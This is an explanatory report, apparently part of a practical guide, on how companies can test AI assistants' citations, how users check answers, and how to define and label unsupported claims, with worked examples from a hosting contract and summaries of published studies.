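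None of these studies tests large models' citations on private business documents. A company can run such a test itself, because value substitution doesn't require access to a model's internal probabilities. A tester changes a figure to another plausible one everywhere the assistant could read it, then asks the question several times with and without the change. Common terms such as notice periods are the best to test, because a model could give a typical value without using the document.

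The test also works for derived claims if the tester recalculates the expected answer. Raising the annual charge from €240,000 to €252,000 should raise the cost of leaving on 30 June from €24,000 to €25,200. If the assistant still answers €24,000, the model is unlikely to have memorized that figure in training, because it was never public. The tester should first look for an old copy of the price schedule that the search can still find.

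## How readers check an answer, and what helps them

A company can test its assistant by changing a figure and asking again, but an employee reading one answer has only the text and its links. The links help if the employee opens them, but recorded behaviour suggests that people seldom do.

### How often people open the sources

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge whether the answers were accurate. They recorded how often the students hovered over a reference, which brings up a preview in most of the assistants, and how often they clicked on one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

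Ouyang and Narechania call the study preliminary, and 12 students are too few to rank the assistants. The questions were also general, and a student who already knows why leaves change colour in autumn has little reason to open a source.

A larger experiment recorded even less checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, counted a check whenever a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, which showed only the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one.

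People describe themselves as more careful than their mouse movements suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use an AI chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verify its responses, and 14 said they always do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 11% of participants said they do not verify at all. Self-reports can include checks that a record of citation clicks would miss, such as searching the web independently, which was among the most common methods in the survey.

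People also check selectively. In the survey, 39% said they double-check when the subject is important or high-stakes, and participants in the qualitative study gave similar reasons. One said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." This saves time when mistakes are easy to spot. But in the hosting answer, the claim that the supplier waived the fee in 2023 reads as naturally as the notice period, so someone following this rule would probably not check it.

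Opening a cited source is often worthwhile because the answer may misrepresent it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 112,000 responses from ten models with web search, scored 761,495 citations and judged that 30.6% distorted the source. These were public questions answered from web pages, so the rate for a company's own contracts could be quite different. Citation quality varied mostly by provider, so a buyer has good reason to measure the particular product.

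### What a citation does to trust

Ding and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ten questions of their own choosing, and ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five citations. In some groups the cited web pages were relevant to the answer, while in others they were taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

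Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation, and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. The citations that raised trust were all post-rationalised. Even the relevant pages played no part in the answers, because the system found them by searching the web for text ChatGPT had already written.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they estimate that a relevant citation raised trust ratings by 0.39 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. A random citation added 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. The standard error on each estimate is about 0.09. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which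 makes the results look more certain than they are. The experiment provides better evidence that relevant-looking citations raise trust slightly than that random ones do.

Trust was lower for answers whose citations participants had checked. This could mean that checking reduces trust, or that people check answers they already doubt. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, and another of their results fits it. After participants checked a random citation, their trust in the following answers did not fall significantly, so an irrelevant source apparently did not make them warier of the assistant in general. However, the participants had little at stake, and an employee who finds a bad citation in an answer about a contract might react more strongly.

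### Errors caught, time, trust and reliance

A company needs to know whether an aid to checking helps readers catch more errors, how long checking takes with it, and whether it changes what people do with the answer. What people do with the answer is called reliance. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Trust is a separate measure that is easy to collect with a questionnaire.

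The most informative comparison comes from Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They gave 162 members of the public 15 short answers extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% were wrong because the researchers had a model write plausible errors. One group could read and search the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

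In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a panel that splits an answer into claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. The panel also flags unsupported claims and points in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each used both the panel and ordinary sentence-level citations while editing texts of about 300 words that a model had drafted.

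In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) showed eight people the smallest passage from which a model could reproduce its answer. Besides their survey, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer with or without indicators of its confidence or sources.

| Aid | Errors caught | Time per answer | Trust in the AI | Reliance |
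|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full source text | about 74% | 46 seconds | 4.1 out of 7 | Accepted 71.5% of answers |
| Three retrieved passages | about 81% | 33 seconds | 4.3 out of 7 | Accepted 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | about 40% | 25 seconds | 5.4 out of 7 | Accepted 86.5% |
| Claim-and-evidence panel | Not measured | No comparison | 3.7 out of 7, against 4.2 with ordinary citations | No significant change |
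| Smallest sufficient passage | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Confidence and source indicators | Not measured | Not measured | Small differences | Not measured |

The first three rows come from the CSIRO experiment, where accepting 70% of the answers would have been about right. The times are for correct judgements only. The percentages of errors caught are estimates from the published averages. If m is the share of wrong answers that readers accepted, and 30% of all answers were wrong, then

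acceptance − accuracy = 0.3m − 0.3(1 − m) = 0.6m − 0.3

because correct answers that readers accepted count equally in both averages and cancel out. For the group with explanations, acceptance was 0.865 and accuracy 0.808, so m is about 0.60 and readers caught about 40% of the errors. Irons and colleagues confirm that the differences are large. The explanation group caught fewer errors than the full-text group by 1.18 standard deviations, and fewer than the passage group by 1.78.

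This barely showed in overall accuracy, which was 85.7% with the full text, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations. The differences were not statistically significant. Most answers were correct, so people who accept almost everything still score well. The problem gets worse as assistants improve. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who approves all of them is 95% accurate but catches no errors. To find out how well its reviewers catch errors, a company should therefore plant some known ones and count how many they find.

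### Why a model's explanation can hide an error

Irons and colleagues use earlier research on automation to explain their results. Retrieving passages automates the search for information but leaves the judgement to the reader. An explanation that recommends a verdict automates part of the judgement too. Readers then think less about the task and learn less about the source, which makes them worse at noticing when the automation fails.

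The explanations also made participants trust the AI that produced the answers considerably more, at 5.4 out of 7, even though they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant why it expects the supplier to waive the leaving fee. It might reply that the account manager's email shows a strong wish to keep the firm's business, and that suppliers often make concessions to customers they value. The reply is coherent and describes a real email, but it repeats the unsupported premise behind the prediction. An employee who judges only whether the explanation makes sense will probably approve it. Reading the email would show that it doesn't mention a fee.

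Parts of the CSIRO design probably made the effect larger. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but the same model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote both the answers and the explanations. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, and it only sometimes flagged wrong answers. Participants in this group also could not open the article. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a justification replaces the source, and an explanation shown beside the source might do less harm.

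According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations tended to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced over-reliance on incorrect ones. Irons and colleagues suggest asking the model to argue both for and against an answer. Earlier work indicates that this may reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it.

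Retrieved passages also have a drawback, since the same arithmetic implies that readers who saw them rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for readers with the full text. The difference in acceptance was clearest for answers that listed or summarised several points, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain everything needed to confirm them. Similarly, an employee who sees only the clause with the 20% rate may reject the correct €24,000 fee because the annual charge used to calculate it is in another document. The assistant should therefore show all the inputs to a calculation together, with a link to the full contract.

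### Claim-and-evidence panels

The NASA researchers became more sceptical with the panel, but did not edit the draft more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by comparing the words of the final text with those of the draft:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits) / (length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing of substance. The average was 0.75 with the panel and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations. With ordinary citations, participants who trusted the model more also edited less, but this relationship disappeared when they used the panel.

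Time pressure is one likely reason. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half the participants mentioned a lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." An employee hurrying to finish a report may well do the same. Participants also found the panel harder to use, and one described it as cluttered on a small laptop screen.

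However, the measure of reliance doesn't distinguish someone who spends 15 minutes checking a draft and finds it correct from someone who never reads it, because both leave it unchanged. A reader could also remove a false claim by changing only one word. The study shows that a warning can change a person's opinion of the model without changing the document they hand in, but because it did not count how many errors participants corrected, it doesn't show that the panel failed to help them find errors.

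### The smallest passage that gives the same answer

An assistant can save readers time by showing them less text, provided it shows the right text. Lin and colleagues define the provenance of an answer as a set of sentences from the full text from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question. The set is minimal if removing any single sentence changes the answer.

The BLIP system first discards large blocks of text that aren't needed to produce the answer, then removes smaller groups of sentences until it can remove no more. In a set of legal contracts, the remaining passages averaged 2.8% of each document. Finding them cost about 1.4 times as much as answering the question. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o which sentences supported its answers, the sentences it chose from the contracts reproduced the answer only 71% of the time.

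The eight participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for ordinary retrieved passages, and said BLIP gave the right amount of information 82% of the time. Without any passages, they typically tried about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches before finding the relevant text. These results are encouraging, but the group was very small, and a passage that readers find useful will not necessarily help them catch errors.

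A passage can reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about when a paper was published. One passage that produced the right year came from another paper's entry in the reference list. Wrong answers can also have a minimal passage.

In contracts, the method can remove an exception that the reader needs to see. If the model did not use an exception that follows the notice period, removing it does not change the answer, so BLIP would delete it. A builder can reduce this risk by highlighting the minimal passage inside the full clause instead of displaying it alone. One participant asked for similar highlights that link sentences to parts of the answer, and Lin and colleagues suggest letting readers expand the passage.

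### Confidence indicators, and labels nobody has tested

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, each participant spent at least 30 seconds studying one screenshot of an answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of the answers were wrong. The indicators included a label of high or low confidence, a percentage, icons for sources, and wording such as "Plant experts agree".

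Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, although the incorrect answers included a starting dose five times too high. Signalling high rather than low confidence raised ratings by about as much as being correct did, from 3.62 to 3.77. The choice of indicator made only a small difference to trust, and that difference disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants could not open the sources or search for anything, so the experiment measured their first impressions rather than how well they check answers.

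In eight interviews from the same project, some people understood a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

Labels for inference could cause similar confusion. A reader might take "calculated" to mean that a program had checked the arithmetic, or "general knowledge" to mean that everyone agrees. No published study appears to have directly tested whether labels such as "inferred" or "not in your documents" help readers catch errors, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

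A company could run a small version of the missing test. Half of a group of employees would see answers with labels, and the other half would see the same answers without them. The answers should include known errors, some with the wrong label, since models often mislabel their own inferences. The company would count the errors caught, the correct answers rejected and the minutes spent, and ask each employee to make the decision the answer was meant to inform.

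### Employees on real work

The NASA participants were professionals, but they worked on assigned texts about papers they did not know well. One objected that people would have needed to read the papers first or bring their own. An employee who negotiated the hosting contract would know its terms and might spot a wrong notice period at once.

Existing studies of real use do not fill this gap. Some users of Bloomberg's pilot assistant must have opened the sources to discover its faulty citations, but Kabra and colleagues do not report how often employees checked sources or how many errors they missed. *Towards Requirements Engineering for RAG Systems* (2025) followed case handlers at a maritime company that certifies ships' compliance with regulations, before and after the company launched a RAG system. The paper examines how the system was developed, not how well the handlers caught mistakes.

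One figure for review time comes from practical work rather than a controlled study. Lin and colleagues work with journalists who extract details from police records, in a project covering more than 1.5 million pages. The journalists often reviewed whole documents by hand until an engineer built a keyword search to find likely passages. The search cut review time by a factor of seven, but it also missed relevant text and returned much that was irrelevant.

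There is thus no good measurement of how many unsupported claims employees catch in answers about their own company's documents. The experiments still support showing readers the source rather than a justification, which helps them less, and giving them enough time to act on their doubts.

### A reading procedure

The following procedure focuses on the claims that could change a decision. In the hosting example, the firm has to decide whether to leave on 30 June, when to send notice and how much money to set aside.

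1. Pick out the claims that the decision rests on. Here they are the notice deadline, the €24,000 fee and the prediction that the supplier will waive it. The notice period, the fee rate and the annual charge also matter because the calculations use them. If the firm is already planning a long move, the remark about several weeks may not matter at all.

2. Open each cited passage and read what surrounds it. The employee should look for exceptions, definitions and the date of the document. If another clause defines "days" as working days, 90 days is 18 weeks, and the deadline moves from 1 April to late February even before allowing for public holidays.

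3. Ask whether the passage states the claim or only suggests it. The contract states the 90 days and the 20%. The email suggests that the supplier values the firm as a customer, but says nothing about the fee, so the firm should budget for the full amount. The price schedule does not even suggest that there was a waiver in 2023.

4. Redo every calculation from the passages, not from the figures in the answer. For the fee, the employee needs the annual charge, the number of months left in the contract year and the rate. It is worth writing down any assumption, such as equal monthly charges.

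5. Treat a claim without a citation as the model's own. The estimate of several weeks may be reasonable, but the person who runs the servers is a better source. A claim whose citation turns out to be irrelevant belongs in the same category until someone finds evidence for it. For the supposed waiver in 2023, that would mean an old invoice or a letter from the supplier.

6. Look for what the answer left out. None of the cited passages will reveal an amendment that the search missed, so the employee should look in the contract folder for later documents, or ask whoever manages the contract.

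Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not replace any of these steps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that this can send the user back to the system that made the claim. Asking for the exact clause is more useful because the employee can compare it with the contract.

After these checks, the firm can rely on the notice period and the fee, subject to any definitions or amendments it found. It should ask the supplier about a waiver in writing and leave both claims about waivers out of its budget.

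### When checking takes longer than it saves

The CSIRO timings give a rough lower limit. At 33 seconds each with passages, eight claims would take just over four minutes, and at 46 seconds each with the full text, about six. Those participants were reading short news articles, though, and did not have to calculate anything or look for amendments. A more realistic estimate for the hosting answer is 12 minutes:

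| Check | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Read the two clauses and the price schedule in context | 4 minutes |
| Redo the fee and the deadline | 2 minutes |
| Read the email for any mention of the fee | 1 minute |
| Look for the 2023 waiver in the price schedule | 1 minute |
| Search for amendments | 4 minutes |

If asking the question and reading the answer takes another two minutes, the assistant saves time only when the employee would have needed more than 14 minutes without it. Someone who has never seen the contract might need 40 minutes to find the documents and work out the answer, and would save 26 minutes. The contract's manager, who knows where everything is, might need ten minutes and would lose four. These times are illustrative, and a company can get its own by timing a few employees on its own questions.

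Whether to check an answer at all depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that the answer contains a serious error, d the chance that checking catches it, L the loss it would cause, t the minutes that checking takes and w the cost of a minute of the employee's time. Checking is worthwhile when

p · d · L > w · t

Suppose the firm sends its notice on 1 April and then learns that the notice period is in working days, so the contract will run until early August. Each extra month costs €20,000 in charges but reduces the leaving fee by €4,000, so a month's delay costs €16,000 if the firm no longer needs the servers. Assume that staff time costs €1 a minute and that checking catches 80% of such errors, roughly the rate with passages in the CSIRO experiment. Then 12 minutes of checking saves money on average whenever the chance of the error is above about one in 1,000, and no current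 assistant is reliable enough to justify skipping the check.

The calculation comes out differently for a question about how far ahead to book a meeting room. If a wrong answer costs €5 of someone's time and checking takes a minute, checking is worthwhile only if the assistant is wrong more than a quarter of the time, so most employees would sensibly accept the answer. But if thousands of people ask the same question, as with an airline's refund rules, the losses add up, and one careful check can serve everyone. The company should then check the answer itself and keep the approved version, instead of leaving each reader to open the link.

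## Deciding what counts as unsupported

How often the assistant makes serious errors determines whether its answers are worth checking, and a company can only learn the error rate by counting. It first has to decide which claims count as errors. The table shows how many of the eight claims in the hosting answer pass under each of three possible rules.

| Claims | Only stated claims pass | Derived claims pass too | True outside claims pass as well |
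|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice; 20% fee; €240,000 a year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fee of €24,000; notice by 1 April | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A move usually takes several weeks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The supplier will probably waive the fee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The supplier waived the fee in 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **3 of 8 (37.5%)** | **5 of 8 (62.5%)** | **6 of 8 (75%)** |

The answer is the same in all three columns, so a vendor could double its score just by choosing a different rule. A buyer comparing two products needs to know which rule produced each score.

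The strictest rule suits the same material as a ban on inference, such as refund terms for customers or safety instructions. The middle rule suits most internal questions about contracts, budgets and compliance. The loosest rule suits planning, drafting and general IT help, where ordinary background knowledge improves answers. It also takes the most work to apply, because someone has to check whether each outside claim is true.

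An assistant can score higher under a strict rule by leaving out useful information. Without the €24,000 fee and the 1 April deadline, the answer's score under the first rule would rise from 37.5% to 50% (three claims out of six). The company should therefore also measure completeness, the share of the necessary points that the answer contains. If those points are the notice period, the rate, the annual charge, the fee and the deadline, the original answer contains all five and the shorter one contains three.

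The failure rate also depends on whether claims or whole answers are scored. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a study done mostly at Amazon, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 3,224 labelled answers. They count an answer as unfaithful if any sentence in it is. By that standard, the hosting answer fails under all three rules. Long answers also fail more often than short ones. If 2% of claims are unsupported and errors occur independently, about 15% of eight-claim answers (1 − 0.98⁸) contain at least one unsupported claim.

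### Unsupported by the source, or false

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much a score depends on whether "hallucination" means unsupported or false. They define two criteria for an answer with claims c and a reference answer R:

- Reference faithfulness: the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support at least one c.
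- Factual correctness: the answer is a hallucination if R contradicts at least one c, or if at least one c is specific, verifiable and false.

Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day and the reference answer is "blue". An answer of "blue" is both factually correct and faithful to the reference. "Green" is neither, and nor is "blue" with a false detail added. The two criteria give different results when the added detail is true. An answer that the sky is blue, in a shade called cerulean, is factually correct but unfaithful to the reference, which does not mention cerulean.

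Valjakka and colleagues had three small open models answer 300 questions from three public test sets. A person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second person labelled 300 of them as a check. Language models then labelled the same answers twice, once with instructions based on each criterion. The table gives the share of answers labelled as hallucinations, calculated from the published error counts.

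| Labeller and criterion | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Llama-3-8B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, factual correctness | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reference faithfulness | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reference faithfulness | 44.7% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 35.7% | 44.3% | 52.3% |

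With GPT-5.4 as the labeller, changing the criterion moved the scores by 34 to 42 percentage points, more than the 13 points that separated the best and worst models in the human labels. All four commercial labelling models still put the three answering models in the same order under both criteria, although GPT-5.4's gap between Gemma and Llama shrank from nine points to less than two under reference faithfulness. The order changed with two of the three small open labelling models.

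The criterion caused most of the shift, not the wording of the instructions. When Valjakka and colleagues kept the factual criterion and only made the instructions longer and more structured, agreement with the human labels barely changed. In another experiment, they cut 138 answers that both people had accepted down to their core. Under reference faithfulness, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the full answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Much of what it flagged in the full answers was therefore extra material.

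Claude's rates changed much less than GPT-5.4's under identical instructions. GPT-5.4 may have applied the definition more literally. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for reference faithfulness, so their experiment cannot show which model applied that criterion better. Either way, a company that leaves its definition vague is partly measuring how the labelling model interprets it.

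They note that faithfulness, rather than factual correctness, is often the right target when a system answers from supplied documents. Their factual criterion would work badly on the hosting answer. Their labellers could settle doubtful claims with Wikipedia or a web search, but they could not use either to check whether a supplier waived a fee in 2023. The criterion also penalises only contradictions and specific false details, so the prediction that the supplier will probably waive the fee would most likely pass, even though it is one of the claims most worth catching in an enterprise assistant.

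### Where people disagree

An early attempt to label the area between supported and fabricated came from Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*. They had people mark passages in news-style and encyclopaedic summaries by ten models of the time, taken from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. They used three categories for text that went beyond the source:

- Questionable text is not clearly a hallucination, and people may classify it differently.
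- Benign text is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- Unwanted text is clearly a hallucination and not benign. It either contradicts the source or is neither supported by it, inferable from it nor true.

In the hosting answer, the remark about several weeks would be benign and the 2023 waiver would be unwanted. The predicted waiver could be questionable or unwanted. The €24,000 fee is harder to classify. It fits the definition of benign because logical reasoning supports it, but it also follows from the source, which is a reason not to call it a hallucination at all.

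The choice of categories to count affected some models much more than others. Each percentage below is the share of a model's summaries with at least one fault in the counted categories, with the model's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
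| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (7) |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9% (7) | 73.8% (7) | 78.7% (5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth to seventh because it often added material that the labellers considered benign. Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, had more unwanted faults but ranked above it once these additions were counted. The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed. Each model's rate is based on only 61 summaries, so a difference of two or three points means little. All of these models are now obsolete.

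Most of the labellers were specialists in hallucination detection, but they too had trouble with the middle categories. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 and 1 mean the same as on Fleiss' kappa. Alpha was 0.75 for the clear cases, which were either consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.68 when benign text counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable text formed a third class. Bao and colleagues calculated these figures after the labellers had discussed their differences. In the first round, when the labellers worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero, partly because some had overlooked errors that others noticed.

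Labellers agree much more when they have a verified answer to compare with. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two people labelled answers from 17 models against verified answers and evidence, and their agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98 on Cohen's kappa. Valjakka and colleagues' two labellers reached 0.81 on short factual questions. Chen and colleagues' labellers, who had to compare answers with source texts of up to 94,000 characters, reached 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa. The materials and statistics differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

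They do suggest that people can usually recognise a wrong fact when the right one is in front of them, and find it harder to decide whether a conclusion follows from a text. An invented invoice date and a generous reading of an email are different faults, but there is no natural line between them, so the company has to choose one and write it down. Writing it down seems to help. In *PRISM* (2026), which tests whether a system can recover a model's instructions from its internal activity, labellers first agreed on hallucinations at a kappa of 0.53. After the researchers rewrote the labelling guide to distinguish unsupported additions from paraphrases and implied content, agreement on a second set of examples was 0.75. Some of the gain may have come from easier examples or the labellers' extra practice.

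### Two rules from finance

Financial analysis includes many derived claims, and two projects in the field set very different standards for when these claims count as supported. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 7,500 questions from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Human reviewers checked that the filing directly supported every statement in each reference answer. Answers could not rely on outside knowledge or unstated assumptions, or add a judgement about a result that the filing only reported. Calculations were allowed, but the reviewers redid each one and removed the question if they could not reproduce the figure.

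Under these rules, the assistant could not call the hosting contract's leaving fee "modest". A strict reviewer might even reject the €24,000 figure, because it relies on an unstated assumption that monthly charges are equal. This strictness makes sense for reference answers, since a mistake in one would distort the score of every model tested against it, but it may be excessive for everyday answers. Jiang and colleagues use a separate error type for the models' own answers, "excessive inference", which covers speculative or overgeneralised conclusions that the facts do not warrant.

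The French company Dragon LLM uses a more lenient rule. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, describe a test in which a language model splits each answer into short claims and labels each claim supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous. "Ambiguous" covers claims that are unclear or only partly supported. They then calculate

faithfulness = (supported + ambiguous) / all claims

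The same instructions also include a support rate, which counts only the supported claims. Suppose the labelling model labels the five stated and derived claims in the hosting answer supported, the predicted waiver ambiguous because the email partly supports it, and the other two claims unsupported. The support rate is 5/8, or 62.5%, but faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%, because it gives the predicted waiver the same credit as a correct calculation.

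The lenient formula can also reverse a comparison. The table shows two hypothetical assistants that each make 100 claims.

| Assistant | Supported | Ambiguous | Unsupported | Support rate | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 85% |
| B | 65 | 30 | 5 | 65% | 95% |

Assistant B looks better on faithfulness, mainly because nearly a third of its claims are too vague or too loosely connected to the documents to judge. Excluding ambiguous claims also has a drawback, since some of them may be sound and the labeller may simply be unsure. A company can report both figures instead of choosing one, so that readers see that 65% of B's claims have clear support and another 30% are in doubt.

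A labelling rule should also settle whether a figure counts as supported when it appears in the document but isn't tied to the year in the claim. In an example from Caillaut and colleagues, a document gave two figures for cash from operating activities, $5,641 and $9,108, without showing which year each belonged to. Asked for the 2023 figure, the company's own model answered $5,641, which matched the reference answer, and received a faithfulness score of 0.20. The model it was built on answered $9,108 and received 1.00. Caillaut and colleagues object that both answers should score the same because both numbers appear in the document, and they note that the document does not show which is right. A guide that required support for the whole claim, including the year, would mark both answers unsupported.

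The score of 0.20 is odd because the formula requires at least five claims to produce it, and the answer was a single number. This suggests that the labelling model treats very short answers unfairly. Caillaut and colleagues also found that the reference answers scored 14 to 21 points lower than the models' answers, and they conclude that the references contain more hallucinations. Some of the references may be poor, but the one in this example is also just a number, so the labelling model may have marked down others like it for being short.

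### Writing the labelling guide

The guide should start with how to split an answer into claims. Chen and colleagues labelled whole sentences, which can hide a supported claim that shares a sentence with an unsupported one. In their example, a sentence places the Battle of Gettysburg near the town of that name and adds that it caused over 50,000 casualties. The source gives the location but not the number of casualties, so the entire sentence counts as unsupported. Splitting it into two claims gives a fairer result and shows which one is unsupported. The guide also needs a rule for repetition, because an assistant that states the notice period three times should not get credit for three claims. Text that makes no factual claim, such as an offer of further help, should be left out of the count.

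The next step is to define which inferences are allowed. Chen and colleagues let labellers accept paraphrases, calculations and conclusions that follow from the article. Labellers could look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people. They marked one answer unsupported because it identified Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer and the article did not give his job title. They marked another contradicted because it gave a bank's share price for 8 August, but the source containing that price was timestamped 1 August.

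A company could allow arithmetic, calendar calculations and the ordinary meanings of words, and require the answer to state any other premise. The claim about the hosting fee would then pass if the answer included the premise that the monthly charges are equal. The guide should include several worked examples from the company's own documents, particularly ones that barely pass or barely fail.

The definition of "unsupported" also has to cover sources that are wrong or disagree. Chen and colleagues told labellers not to penalise an answer for repeating a mistake in the article. That is right for measuring support, but the company should record such cases separately, because an employee who follows an outdated clause could still miss a deadline. When sources conflicted, labellers considered their date and authority. If two labels seemed equally appropriate, they chose "contradicted" over "not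 mentioned", and "not mentioned" over "supported".

*Halluscoring 2026* counted a wrong answer that came with hesitation or an admission of ignorance as an error but not as a hallucination. That distinction is reasonable for research into overconfidence, but in a business test it would let an assistant improve its score by adding "probably" to its guesses. It is safer to treat the hedge as part of the claim. "The supplier will probably waive the fee" is supported only if the passages make a waiver more likely than not, and the email does not. "The sources do not mention a waiver" is different because it is a claim about the documents, which a labeller can check.

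Labellers should grade harm separately from support. The remark about several weeks and the supposed waiver in 2023 both lack a source, but only the waiver claim could leave €24,000 out of the firm's budget. Three grades are probably enough. A claim is serious if acting on it could cost significant money, break a rule or hurt someone, minor if it would waste some time, and negligible otherwise. The company can then report the number of serious unsupported claims per 100 answers beside the overall rate. A single score weighted by harm would hide whether an assistant makes many minor unsupported claims or a few serious ones.

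Finally, two people should label the same sample without seeing each other's work, and the company should publish their agreement with the score. The raw percentage is not enough, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each person marks 10 of 100 claims as unsupported, but only five of those claims are marked by both. They agree on 90 claims, so pₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. Valjakka and colleagues' labellers also agreed on 90% of answers, but their kappa was 0.81 because hallucinations were common in that sample and chance agreement was only about one half.

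If kappa is low, the labellers should discuss their disagreements, revise the guide and label a fresh sample. A third person can settle any remaining disagreements. A small pilot is worthwhile even with expert labellers. Bao and colleagues tried 30 examples first and found that many summaries required knowledge of European sports that their labellers lacked, and that some source passages contradicted themselves.

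### Choosing the test questions

Scores under the same guide will vary with the questions asked. If every test question has a clear answer in one document, the test won't show what the assistant does when the document is missing or out of date. A company needs at least the following types of question, shown with examples from the hosting contract.

| Type | Question and conditions | What a good answer does |
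|---|---|---|
| Answerable | How much notice does the contract require? | Gives 90 days and cites the clause |
| Requires inference | What would it cost to leave on 30 June? | Gives €24,000, the inputs and any assumption |
| Unanswerable | Has the supplier ever waived the fee? | Explains that the sources do not contain this |
| Partly answerable | What would leaving take? (price schedule removed) | Gives the notice period and fee rule, but no total |
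| Outdated source | How much notice is required? (dated 60-day amendment added) | Gives 60 days and cites the amendment |
| Unresolved conflict | The same, but nothing shows which text prevails | Gives both periods and points out the conflict |

Published business tests use similar categories. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) divides its questions into those with sufficient evidence, those with conflicting evidence and those without an answer. The first group includes simple look-ups, calculations, comparisons and judgements about what the evidence implies. The benchmark creates some of its unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones, which a company could copy with little effort. *Overcoming the "Impracticality" of RAG* (2026) also tags questions that involve several reasoning steps, calculation or negation, because models often fail on them. Such tags help a builder see which kinds of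 inference go wrong.

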